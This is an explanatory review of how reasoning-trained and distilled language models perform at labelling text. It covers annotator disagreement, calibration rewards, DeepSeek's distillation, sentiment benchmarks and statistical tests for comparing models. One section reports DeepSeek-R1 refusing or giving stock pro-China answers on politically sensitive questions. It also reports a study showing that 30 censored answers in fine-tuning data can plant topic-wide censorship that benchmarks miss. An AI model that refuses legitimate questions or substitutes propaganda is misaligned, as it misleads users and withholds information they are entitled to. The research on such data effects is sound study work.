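Ni and colleagues tested whether models can predict disagreement among people. Their study, first released in 2025 and published in 2026, covers hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and emotions in online comments, with separate datasets for positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. For each item, a model had to state the percentage of annotators who would choose the positive label. The prompt included the original guideline and an instruction to consider why people might disagree.

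The comparison paired DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models distilled from it, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, with non-reasoning models built on the same base models. The non-reasoning models answered both directly and when prompted to reason first. Testing five model sizes on five datasets, with and without worked examples, gave 50 comparisons.

Ni and colleagues measured disagreement by the average distance between the predicted and actual shares, and by the correlation between the predicted and actual spread of labels. For a share p, the spread is p(1 − p), which is zero when everyone agrees and highest at an even split. Three invented posts show how the two measures can conflict.

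| Share calling the post hateful | Annotators | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Post 2 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Post 3 | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Average distance (lower is better) | | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Correlation of spread (higher is better) | | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Model X's predictions are closer to the actual shares on average, but it predicts as much disagreement about post 3 as about post 2. Model Y overestimates disagreement on every post but correctly identifies post 2 as the most disputed.

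The researchers used 1,000 random items from each dataset, plus 200 disputed items on which the minority included at least two annotators and made up between a third and a half of the total. On the random items, they also calculated F1 for the majority label, counting a prediction above 50% as positive.

The next table shows how often the reasoning-trained models won. The first column of results gives the published rates, which match a count in which the reasoning-trained model has to beat the better of the ordinary model's two modes. The other columns give a recount of the full results against each mode separately.

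| Reasoning-trained model wins on | Against the better mode (published) | Against direct answers | Against prompted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, disputed items | 18% | 50% | 22% |
| Distance, random items | 62% | 80% | 62% |
| Correlation of spread, random items | 40% | 72% | 52% |
| Majority-label F1, random items | 36% | 50% | 44% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning significantly harms the prediction of disagreement when people are strongly divided, and report that it also lowers majority-label F1. But if all three methods were equally good, the reasoning-trained model would beat both of the others only a third of the time. It does so 36% of the time on F1, which is not evidence that it performs worse. On disputed items it does so only 18% of the time, a shortfall that comes almost entirely from the comparison with prompted reasoning.

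Prompted reasoning helped the ordinary models, beating their direct answers in 70% of comparisons on disputed items and in 64% to 72% on the three measures for random items. But the practical differences were modest. On disputed items, the average distance was 0.225 with prompted reasoning, 0.251 with direct answers and 0.255 for the reasoning-trained models. On random items, the reasoning-trained models came closest, at 0.230, compared with 0.239 for prompted reasoning and 0.259 for direct answers.

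The F1 result also depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked for the most likely majority label ten times instead of asking for a percentage, the reasoning-trained models did better on F1 in 62.5% of comparisons. But the share of "yes" answers over those ten runs was a poor estimate of human disagreement. The stated percentage was closer to the real split in 98% of comparisons on disputed items. This is partly because a model that always predicted the majority label correctly would give the same answer all ten times, even on a disputed item. Asking about disagreement directly is therefore a better way to find disputed items.

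### Why the disputed items favor cautious predictions

On the disputed items, the annotators' share always lies between one third and two thirds, so a model that answered "50%" every time would have a distance of at most 0.167. All 50 results from reasoning-trained models and at least 95 of the 100 from ordinary models were worse than this. None of the methods did well on this test, and a model could improve its score by moving every prediction toward 50%.

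Reasoning-trained models seem to predict less disagreement among annotators than non-reasoning models do. Ni and colleagues read the 40 hate speech items on which DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 differed most, half with high annotator disagreement and half with low. V3 predicted a more even split than R1 on 87.5% of them. This would help V3 on disputed items and hurt it on randomly chosen ones, where annotators agree more often, which fits the results.

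The traces suggest why the predictions differed. R1 mostly applied the written guideline as if all annotators would apply it the same way, while V3 described how people from different backgrounds might react. When one post mocked "the left" for panicking about a Supreme Court retirement, R1 did not treat "the left" as a group that the guideline protects. In similar cases, V3 wrote that people who identify with the left might take offence.

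V3's wider spread did not always reflect real disagreement. V3 tended to give higher hate scores to posts with capital letters and exclamation marks. For the post "DEFEND EUROPA", which no annotator called hateful, V3 predicted 60% and R1 predicted 30%. V3 also underrated hostility in polite language. For a post about Muslims that 75% of annotators called hateful, R1 predicted 70% and V3 only 30%. These cases may not be typical, because they come from one pair of models and the researchers chose cases where the two models differed.

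### Is training on single right answers the cause?

Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer may weaken a model's ability to represent several defensible ones. Their experiment cannot separate this effect from other differences between the models. Four of the five reasoning-trained models learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs rather than through their own reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Their ordinary counterparts also had preference tuning, which may itself help a model predict what different people think. The reasoning-trained models produced their percentages with some randomness, while the ordinary models always chose the most likely next word. Random variation in a single trace would increase the average distance, which averaging several traces might reduce.

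Writing a trace does not seem harmful in itself, since prompted reasoning helped. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports further evidence for this from seven reasoning models. The study used items on which 100 people had judged how two sentences relate or which of two explanations is better. It compared each model's token scores, before and after the trace, with how the human answers were split. The scores moved closer to the human split in 19 of 21 cases, although accuracy sometimes fell.

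Chen and colleagues also gave each model traces written by the others. On one of the three datasets, the choice of trace explained 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 9% of the variation in distance from the human split, while the model reading the trace explained 83%. They conclude that the trace determines the top label but has little influence on how the model divides the remaining probability. If so, any damage reasoning training does to that division would lie mainly in the model rather than in the trace. The study cannot show whether such damage exists, because it includes no non-reasoning counterparts.

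A trace may also contain information about disagreement that is missing from the final answer. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models judged how likely a conclusion was, and Gemini 3 wrote longer traces on items where people's judgements varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. Trace length could therefore help to identify disputed items, although the correlation was weaker for the other models tested.

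The best evidence about training concerns confidence, not disagreement. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model in two ways on questions with one right answer. One version earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also stated a confidence q between 0 and 1 and lost points for being miscalibrated:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

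This reward subtracts 0.81 points for a wrong answer given at 90% confidence but only 0.04 for one given at 20%. The simpler reward gives zero for a wrong answer at any confidence.

| Model | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

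After training that rewarded only correctness, the model got 37% of the training task's test questions wrong, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. These figures are consistent with a model that states almost complete confidence in every answer. Both versions trained on questions with one right answer, so the reward explains the overconfidence better than the question type does.

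Even this training may not produce finely graded confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained with the same reward used only a few confidence values and gave the same values to correct and incorrect answers. Using so few values also causes the ties that make stated confidence hard to use under a strict false-alarm limit.

The same reward could in principle teach a model to report disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators call a post hateful, and each training step compares the model's label with one randomly chosen annotator's label instead of the majority label. If the model answers "hateful" with confidence q, its expected penalty is 0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q². This is 0.40 when q is 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.24 when q is 0.6, the share of annotators who call the post hateful. Training two copies of one base model, one on randomly chosen annotators' labels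 and the other on majority labels, would test Ni and colleagues' explanation more directly than comparing models with different training histories.

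## What do small distilled reasoning models keep and lose?

Differences in training history matter most for the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and released in January 2025. Researchers often test these models because anyone can download them and each has a non-reasoning counterpart of the same size. The results are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the distilled 8-billion-parameter model judged pairs of answers much better than Llama 3.1 8B, while the distilled 32-billion-parameter model caught fewer unsafe messages than Qwen2.5 32B when false alarms had to be rare.

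### How DeepSeek made them

*DeepSeek-R1* describes four steps in training the full-sized, 671-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model, V3-Base, on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check. The resulting model helped produce about 800,000 samples, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base again on those. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

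DeepSeek made the small models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the 800,000 samples, with two or three passes through the collection. It skipped both rounds of reinforcement learning, so the small models learned to reproduce the samples but were never rewarded for reaching a right answer of their own. They also missed the rewards based on human preferences at the end of R1's training. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that the distilled models did better than small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning.

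About 600,000 of the samples are reasoning traces. The intermediate model wrote several for each question, and DeepSeek discarded those that didn't reach the correct answer, mixed languages or were hard to read. Most of the other samples come from the data DeepSeek used to train V3, its non-reasoning model. The token shares in the table follow from the published average lengths.

| Domain | Samples | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
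|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and logic | 20,519 | 3% | 2% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 6% |

The general samples include creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play, but DeepSeek does not mention labelling. A model trained on this collection gets a lot of practice at problems with one right answer and very little at applying someone else's category definitions.

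The starting models differ too. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions are poor evidence about labelling because they began as Qwen2.5-Math models, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions began as general base models with no instruction tuning. Only the 70-billion-parameter version began as an instruction-tuned assistant, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

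This affects what a comparison with the non-reasoning twin can show. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), a study of how distilled models imitate their teachers, pairs all six with instruction-tuned models. Only the 70-billion-parameter pair compares a model with itself before and after distillation. In the other five, the twin had its maker's instruction tuning and the distilled model had DeepSeek's samples instead. The study argues that any difference within a pair must come from the reasoning patterns the distilled model absorbed, but that does not follow for these five.

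### Sentiment labels, compared with the ordinary twin

Huang and Wang compared four distilled models with their non-reasoning counterparts on the three sentiment tasks they had used to test thinking switches. They also compared full-sized R1 with V3. The table gives F1 scores, with the non-reasoning model first. "Best" is the number of worked examples, from 0 to 50, at which each model did best.

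| Pair | Films, no examples | Films, best | Products, no examples | Products, best | Emotions, no examples | Emotions, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B (Llama) | 97.6 → 92.2 | 97.8 → 95.7 | 67.2 → 58.3 | 75.8 → 69.6 | 27.9 → 21.0 | 33.4 → 32.2 |
| 14B (Qwen) | 97.3 → 95.8 | 99.1 → 97.5 | 74.7 → 61.9 | 86.5 → 78.5 | 38.0 → 34.0 | 39.6 → 38.7 |
| 32B (Qwen) | 97.8 → 96.0 | 98.4 → 97.1 | 63.8 → 69.0 | 84.3 → 80.5 | 34.0 → 34.7 | 37.9 → 41.1 |
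| 70B (Llama) | 98.0 → 97.1 | 99.3 → 98.0 | 82.5 → 64.1 | 86.5 → 73.8 | 38.6 → 34.0 | 39.8 → 44.6 |
| Full R1 (V3) | 97.9 → 78.0 | 99.3 → 99.3 | 81.6 → 78.3 | 86.6 → 91.4 | 39.1 → 42.8 | 42.2 → 46.0 |

Huang and Wang count the reasoning model as losing all ten comparisons on film reviews, eight of ten on product reviews and five of ten on emotions, though one of the film-review losses is a tie at 99.3. The overall record is worse without full-sized R1, which is not a distilled model. The small models lost all eight of their comparisons on film reviews, seven of eight on product reviews and five of eight on emotions.

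Full-sized R1's loss of 19.9 points on film reviews is more likely due to the form of its answers than to misjudging the reviews' tone. Without examples in the prompt, R1 scored 78.0, while the distilled 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.2. With five examples, the loss disappeared and R1 got about three of 435 reviews wrong, which suggests it could already judge their tone.

For the four distilled models alone, the average loss on film reviews was 2.4 points without examples and 1.6 with the best number of examples. Examples hardly helped these models catch up on product reviews, where the loss fell from 8.7 to 7.7 points. On emotions, examples turned a loss of 3.7 points into a gain of 1.5. DeepSeek warns that worked examples containing step-by-step reasoning may hurt R1's performance. Huang and Wang's examples did no such damage, possibly because they gave only a text and its label and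 left the explanation blank.

Some of these gaps are too small to trust. The film test has about 435 reviews, so a gap of 1.3 points amounts to about six reviews. The emotion test has 600 comments, and a gap of three or four points there could be chance. Choosing the best of seven prompts on the test set also inflates both models' scores. The product-review losses at 14 and 70 billion parameters are too big for these explanations, and the largest is in the 70-billion-parameter pair, the only one that compares the same model before and after distillation. A lack of instruction tuning in the starting model cannot explain that loss, because Llama 3.3 70B Instruct already had it. Distillation must have displaced or overridden an ability the model had before.

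### What went wrong on the product reviews

Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, tested the same R1 models on the same data a year earlier and published more detail. The two studies are not independent, but the earlier one helps explain the losses. Of the 551 product reviews in the test, 339 are "strongly positive", so an annotator that gave every review that label would be 62% accurate. Without examples, the distilled models of 8, 14 and 70 billion parameters scored 54%, 58% and 60%.

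The distilled models were not guessing, since their weighted F1 scores were well above the 47 they would have got by labeling every review strongly positive. For every distilled model, at every number of examples, weighted F1 was higher than accuracy. Accuracy is the average recall over the classes, weighted by their size, so weighted F1 can exceed it only if precision is higher than recall in the classes that carry most of the weight. Because 62% of the reviews were strongly positive, the models almost certainly gave many of those reviews a milder label.

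GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake. Even with examples, it labeled 39 of the 339 "strongly positive" reviews "positive", and it never labeled a "positive" review "strongly positive". The boundary between the two labels is a convention of the dataset, based on star ratings. In one review, a buyer praised a memory card's storage and its use in an action camera but wrote "Got duped" because the sale price turned out to be the normal price. The reference label is "strongly positive", but GPT-4o chose "positive". Full-sized R1 chose "negative" after repeatedly returning to the word "duped" in its trace.

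So the distilled models may still recognise a favourable review but be worse at matching the dataset's line between the two labels. Worked examples helped three of the four distilled models more than their non-reasoning counterparts, though those three started from lower scores. All four still finished 3.8 to 12.7 points behind. Huang and Wang did not publish the distilled models' errors by class, so it is unclear whether judging intensity is the only problem.

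### How much of the gap to full-sized R1 comes from size?

A distilled model can fall short of R1 because it is smaller or because distillation failed to pass on R1's advantages. Comparisons with the ordinary models help separate these causes. R1's lead over a distilled model is the sum of three gaps: R1's lead over V3, V3's lead over the ordinary twin, and the twin's lead over the distilled model. The second gap involves no reasoning training, so it gives a rough estimate of the effect of size. The table uses the scores with the best number of examples. A negative number means the distilled model beat its twin.

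| Task and size | R1's lead over the distilled model | R1 over V3 | V3 over the twin | Twin over the distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, 8B | 21.8 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.2 |
| Products, 14B | 12.9 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| Products, 32B | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Products, 70B | 17.6 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 12.7 |
| Emotions, 8B | 13.8 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Emotions, 14B | 7.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Emotions, 32B | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.3 | −3.2 |
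| Emotions, 70B | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | −4.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, size accounts for half of the gap between the distilled model and R1 on products and nearly two thirds on emotions. From 14 billion upward, size hardly matters on products, because ordinary models given examples came within 2.3 points of V3. The distilled models fell behind R1 there because they scored below their ordinary counterparts and did not make the gain that R1 had made over V3. On emotions, the two largest distilled models scored above their ordinary counterparts, and the largest nearly matched R1.

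The earlier study found that the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, built on Qwen, outscored the 70-billion-parameter one, built on Llama, by 6.69 points on product reviews. Huang and Wang concluded that the starting architecture matters more than size and pointed to diminishing returns from the Llama model. Their later results do not fit that explanation, because the ordinary Llama model outscored the ordinary Qwen model on product reviews, by 18.7 points without examples and 2.2 with them. Llama was the better starting point for this task, and distillation reversed the order. On films and emotions, the distilled Llama model still did better than the distilled Qwen model.

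Compression may also widen the gap between the distilled models and R1. In the earlier study, the distilled models ran on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, but a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. The researchers must have compressed it or run it partly outside the card, while R1 ran on DeepSeek's own servers. The 70-billion-parameter model was also slower than R1 despite being smaller, taking about 90 seconds per film review, against 20 for R1 and under 3 for GPT-4o. On product reviews, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap non-reasoning model, beat the best result from each of the four distilled models.

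*CNSocialDepress* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) compares R1, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model and its twin, Qwen2.5 14B, on a different task. Each model read all of a Chinese social media user's posts and decided whether the user was at risk of depression. F1 was 0.872 for R1, 0.900 for the distilled model and 0.894 for Qwen. The paper describes a test set of 33 users, but the scores are consistent with 36, half of them at risk. If so, the distilled model caught all 18 at-risk users and wrongly flagged four others, Qwen caught 17 and wrongly flagged three, and R1 caught 17 and wrongly flagged four. These counts differ by at most one user, which is too little to rank the models.

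The written justifications differed more. When the models had to analyse each user under six headings, the overlap with the experts' wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.076 for Qwen, 0.191 for the distilled model and 0.301 for R1. The distilled model thus moved toward R1 in its written analyses, although it labelled about as well as Qwen. But the three models scored close together on two other measures of similarity, and R1 scored lowest on one.

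### Knowledge, instructions and unreadable answers

A low labelling score can result from several different losses, each with a different remedy. Lost knowledge is the hardest to fix with a prompt. The 8-billion-parameter results suggest that some of this loss comes from small model size. Some may also come from distillation, since the distilled 32-billion-parameter model was less accurate than Qwen2.5 on one of Yoon and colleagues' sets of short factual questions. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the product-review results, though, because telling "positive" from "strongly positive" requires almost no knowledge.

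Lost instruction-following is a more likely explanation on tasks with detailed guidelines. Even full-sized R1 scored slightly lower than V3 on a test of following format instructions (83.3 against 86.1). DeepSeek credits R1's ability to follow such instructions to instruction data in the last stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it distilled the small models without reinforcement learning. It reported the distilled models' results on two mathematics benchmarks, two programming benchmarks and one graduate-level science benchmark, none of which tests whether a model follows a guideline.

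*Trustworthiness-as-Reward* (Zhao, Shen and Pan, 2025) tested the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on a task where this weakness was extreme. The model had to answer fifteen yes/no questions about a biomedical abstract and then choose the abstract's subject categories from a list of fifteen, several of which could apply. Before any further training, it answered only 2.4% of the questions correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was evidently not answering in a usable form. Its F1 of 0.34 on the categories is therefore weak evidence of whether it understood the abstracts. This model is also one of the two versions that began as mathematics models.

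Unreadable answers can distort results for ordinary models as well. Averaged over all numbers of prompt examples, Huang and Wang's film-review scores were 91.5 for ordinary models and 86.7 for reasoning models, with standard deviations of 20.8 and 25.7. For the standard deviations to be that large, some runs in both groups must have scored below 50, which is roughly what guessing gives on a two-class task. No film-review score printed for an individual model is below 78, so the failures occurred at numbers of examples for which individual scores aren't printed. Prompts with dozens of long reviews may have exceeded what the software could read. Whatever the cause, the ordinary models' average lead of 4.8 points may largely reflect how often runs failed in each group.

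A user can quickly check for this problem by counting the answers that contain no valid label. Liu and colleagues' distilled judges sometimes produced malformed outputs, which reinforcement learning almost eliminated. DeepSeek did not apply that step to its small models. It also found that reasoning models repeat themselves more when they always choose the most likely next word, so it tested its own models with some randomness. An annotator who turns randomness off to get repeatable labels may therefore get more malformed outputs.

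### Which habits carry over?

Distilled models pick up the way their teacher reasons. *ReJump* (2025), which represents a reasoning trace as a tree of attempted solutions, compared distilled models with their teachers and their starting models on competition mathematics and a number puzzle. In most cases, the distilled models' traces resembled the teacher's more than the starting model's. After distillation, the models tried more solutions, and more varied ones. A smaller share of these attempts succeeded, but the models got more final answers right.

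That trade helps when a model can tell which attempt is correct, for example by putting the numbers back into the equation, but a sentiment label can't be checked this way. If distilled models do the same when labelling, they would consider more readings of a review without getting better at choosing between them. This would fit the losses on sentiment and the gains in judging mathematics and code, but *ReJump* did not test labelling.

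Other behaviors barely carried over. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China. Three American models treated none of them as harmful, but R1 responded to every one with a refusal or a stock answer praising China, usually without writing a trace. DeepSeek's six distilled models refused or gave stock answers on only 0.15% to 0.30% of the prompts, compared with 13.4% for V3. The few refusals by distilled models mostly concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre and often followed a short, irrelevant trace. In one case, the model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then declined to answer.

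A plausible reason is that most of the 800,000 samples are mathematics and code, where such topics do not come up, and the traces come from an intermediate model that had not yet had its final harmlessness training. Naseh and colleagues suspect that a few censored answers got into the collection anyway.

They then tested how few censored answers it would take to make another model censor. They fine-tuned an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning samples plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 other prompts about Taiwan (95.5%). With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if all ten gave the same one-sentence refusal. It also censored answers on other sensitive topics, and it more often answered science questions without a reasoning trace. Its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks were largely unaffected,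 so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed these changes.

A distilled annotator can therefore acquire a strong bias on one topic from a tiny part of its training data. The study's prompts were questions to answer, not texts to label, so it does not show how R1 or its small versions would label a post about Taiwan. If a model replied with a stock statement instead of a label, the missing labels would cluster on the topic a political scientist might be studying. Counting unreadable answers by topic would reveal that problem, but it would miss a bias in valid labels that lean one way.

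### Does training on the labelling task restore what was lost?

Further training can restore much of what small distilled models lose. Zhao, Shen and Pan fine-tuned the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on about 11,000 biomedical abstracts with known categories and tested it on about 1,100 others.

| Model and training | Reasoning | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, no further training | Fifteen questions | 0.342 |
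| Distilled 7B, reinforcement learning only | Fifteen questions | 0.638 |
| Distilled 7B, fine-tuned | None | 0.820 |
| Distilled 7B, fine-tuned | Fifteen questions | 0.786 and 0.802 |
| Distilled 7B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | Fifteen questions | 0.835 |
| Claude 3.7, no training | None | 0.640 |
| Claude 3.7, no training | Fifteen questions | 0.662 |

Almost all of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the labels, without any reasoning. The best version's lead over this approach is about 0.15 in the paper's abstract but 0.015 in its results tables. The paper also reports two scores for fine-tuning with the fifteen questions, and the unexplained difference between them, 0.016, is at least as large as the lead in the tables.

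Reinforcement learning alone nearly doubled the F1 score, yet the model still answered fewer than 1% of the fifteen questions correctly. It had learned to produce better category lists without following the instructions for how to reach them. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers to 80%. If a guideline requires certain checks, examples that demonstrate those checks seem necessary, because a reward for the final label does not teach them.

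These results cannot show that training restores what distillation removed. Claude 3.7, a much stronger model, reached only 0.66 without such training, so much of the rise to 0.82 probably came from learning how this dataset assigns its categories. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model might have learned that at least as well, but Zhao and colleagues did not train one.

Jin, Ashrafi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder*, gave the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and a distilled 7-billion-parameter model the same training to tell Chinese text written by AI from text written by people. They fine-tuned both models at three settings that controlled how much of each model the training could change. Both models gave a label directly through an added output layer, without a reasoning trace.

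| Training setting | Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled R1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 94.3% | 90.8% |
| Medium change | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Largest change | 95.9% | 92.9% |

The ordinary model, Qwen, was more accurate every time, by 3.0 to 4.8 points. At the best setting, both models caught more than 99% of the AI-written texts, but the distilled model wrongly flagged 14.0% of the human-written ones, compared with 7.9% for Qwen. Jin and colleagues did not try a higher decision threshold, which might close some of that gap. They describe the distilled model as a version of Qwen2.5-7B, but DeepSeek built it on the mathematics model, so its lower accuracy could predate the distillation.

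The matched pairs of search rerankers described earlier are better evidence of the effect of the traces alone, and in those pairs, too, the models trained without traces did better.

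## How can one test which kind of model suits a given labelling job?

Results vary so much between tasks that McLaren and colleagues advise researchers to test candidate models on their own material. A fair test takes six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of real items and have at least three people label each one independently, following the written guideline.
2. Check that these people agree with one another well above chance.
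3. Split the sample at random into a fitting half and a test half.
4. Settle the wording of the prompt on the fitting half, then leave it alone.
5. On the fitting half, find the threshold for each model that gives the lowest total cost of errors.
6. Run every model on the test half with its own threshold and compare the costs.

Rare labels need a larger sample. If 10% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 400 split in half has about 20 hateful posts in each half, and missing one more of them lowers recall by five percentage points. A user can add posts that are likely to be hateful, but then has to reweight the results to match the real mix of posts.

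### Do people agree on the labels?

Checking one model against another without human labels can be misleading, as Mao (2026) shows in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*. In this astronomy pilot, two human annotators and five models labelled the same 90 items. Each item paired a research question with abstracts of later papers, and the annotator had to decide whether those papers answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or did not address it.

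| Annotators compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Non-expert and each of the five models | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two newest models, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 items. Anyone who validated one against the other would have overestimated its agreement with the professional team almost threefold. Their agreement with the professionals (0.21 for both) was also no higher than that of the much older GPT-4.1 (0.26).

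Models can also agree because they default to the same labels. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had a kappa of 0.71, but both rarely used the label "answered", which GPT-4.1 gave to 25 items. A shared default does not explain the 0.60 between the two newest models, because they used all four labels.

Mao blames the label definitions rather than the models, since two careful people could not apply the definitions consistently either. The sample is small, and the non-expert had written one of the systems under test, though blinded to which system had produced each item. Still, when people agree this little, the sensible next step is to rewrite the guideline, because no model's score against such labels means much.

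### Why a threshold of 0.5 can pick the wrong model

In this invented example, a moderator tests a non-reasoning model and a reasoning model on 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. Each model gets four penalty points for every hateful post it misses and one for every false alarm.

| Model and threshold | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 94.0% | 180 |
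| Reasoning, 0.5 | 80 | 30 | 95.0% | 110 |
| Direct, fitted at 0.15 | 92 | 60 | 93.2% | 92 |
| Reasoning, fitted at 0.05 | 82 | 36 | 94.6% | 108 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the reasoning model has higher accuracy and a lower weighted error, which counts a miss as worse than a false alarm. With fitted thresholds, the direct model has the lower weighted error. Its scores are spread out, so lowering its threshold catches 32 more hateful posts but adds 40 false alarms. The reasoning model's scores lie close to 0 or 1, so lowering its threshold changes few of its labels. The reasoning model still has higher accuracy with fitted thresholds, because accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally.

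If both models were calibrated, the cost formula would give a threshold of 0.2 for each. Fitting the threshold on labelled items does not require calibration. When a job has a false-alarm limit instead of error costs, the user can choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit. Users without token scores can fit a threshold to stated confidence or to the share of positive labels over repeated runs.

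Published comparisons, such as *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, often omit this step.

The prompt needs to stay fixed because small changes to it can alter many labels. When Mao reran the original prompt on GPT-4.1, the new labels agreed with the old ones at a kappa of at least 0.91. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered the kappa to 0.68, and replacing the label names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions lowered it to 0.57.

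### Is the difference larger than chance?

Even with fitted thresholds, one model may score higher than another by chance. When two models label the same items, McNemar's test checks whether chance could plausibly explain their difference in accuracy.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 20 |
| A wrong | 12 | 28 |

A scores 80% and B scores 76%. The 168 items that both models got right or both got wrong carry no information about which is better, so the test leaves them out. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the test to compare two language models, describes the reasoning for the rest. If the models were equally good, each of the remaining 32 items would be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

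(20 − 12)² / (20 + 12) = 2.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.16, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. The same rates on 1,000 items would be much stronger evidence that the models differ.

| | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right | 20 | 100 |
| Only B right | 12 | 60 |
| Gap in accuracy | 4 points | 4 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 2.0 | 10.0 |
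| p-value | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 95% interval for the true gap | −1.5 to 9.5 points | 1.5 to 6.5 points |

*LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a more conservative version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This lowers the statistics to 1.5 (p = 0.22) and 9.5 (p = 0.002). An exact calculation using coin-toss probabilities also gives p = 0.22 for the smaller sample.

A sample of 200 can therefore reveal only large gaps. If one model is right and the other wrong on 16% of items, as here, the observed gap has to reach about six points to be significant. A true gap of four points would produce a significant result less than a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 780 items, according to a formula from Connor (1987) that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites for large samples. Tseng and colleagues used 200 items per dataset,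 about a quarter of that.

Splitting the sample makes a difference between models even harder to detect. A user who labels 200 items and uses half to fit thresholds needs a gap of about eight points on the other half. Swapping the halves and fitting again gives a test result for every item, although the two sets of thresholds will differ slightly.

The test result depends on the number of disagreements as well as the sample size. If A alone had been right on 10 items and B alone on two, the gap would still be four points, but the statistic would be 5.3 (p = 0.02, or 0.04 by the exact calculation). Two modes of one model may disagree less often than two different models, so a smaller sample can be enough to compare them.

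Comparing many models raises the chance that one wins by luck. *LLMAdBench* corrects for this with Holm's procedure. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, the next below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and so on until one misses its threshold.

McNemar's test treats all errors alike. To test a difference in errors weighted by seriousness, a user can draw test items at random with replacement, recalculate the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the middle 95% of those differences excludes zero, the original difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which items were sampled.

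### Can the model replace a human annotator?

The better of two models may still be worse than a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the other annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

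Suppose Ana, Ben and the model label a post hateful, and Cara labels it harmless. When Cara is left out, the model's label matches both remaining people's labels and Cara's matches neither, so the model's label is closer to theirs. When Ana is left out, Ben and Cara disagree, so the model's label and Ana's each match one of the two, which is a tie. The same happens when Ben is left out.

Repeating this for 100 posts might give the following counts.

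| Person left out | Model closer | Person closer | Tied | p-value | Model wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 8 | 88 | 0.043 | No |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 84 | 0.007 | Yes |
| Cara | 14 | 8 | 78 | below 0.001 | Yes |

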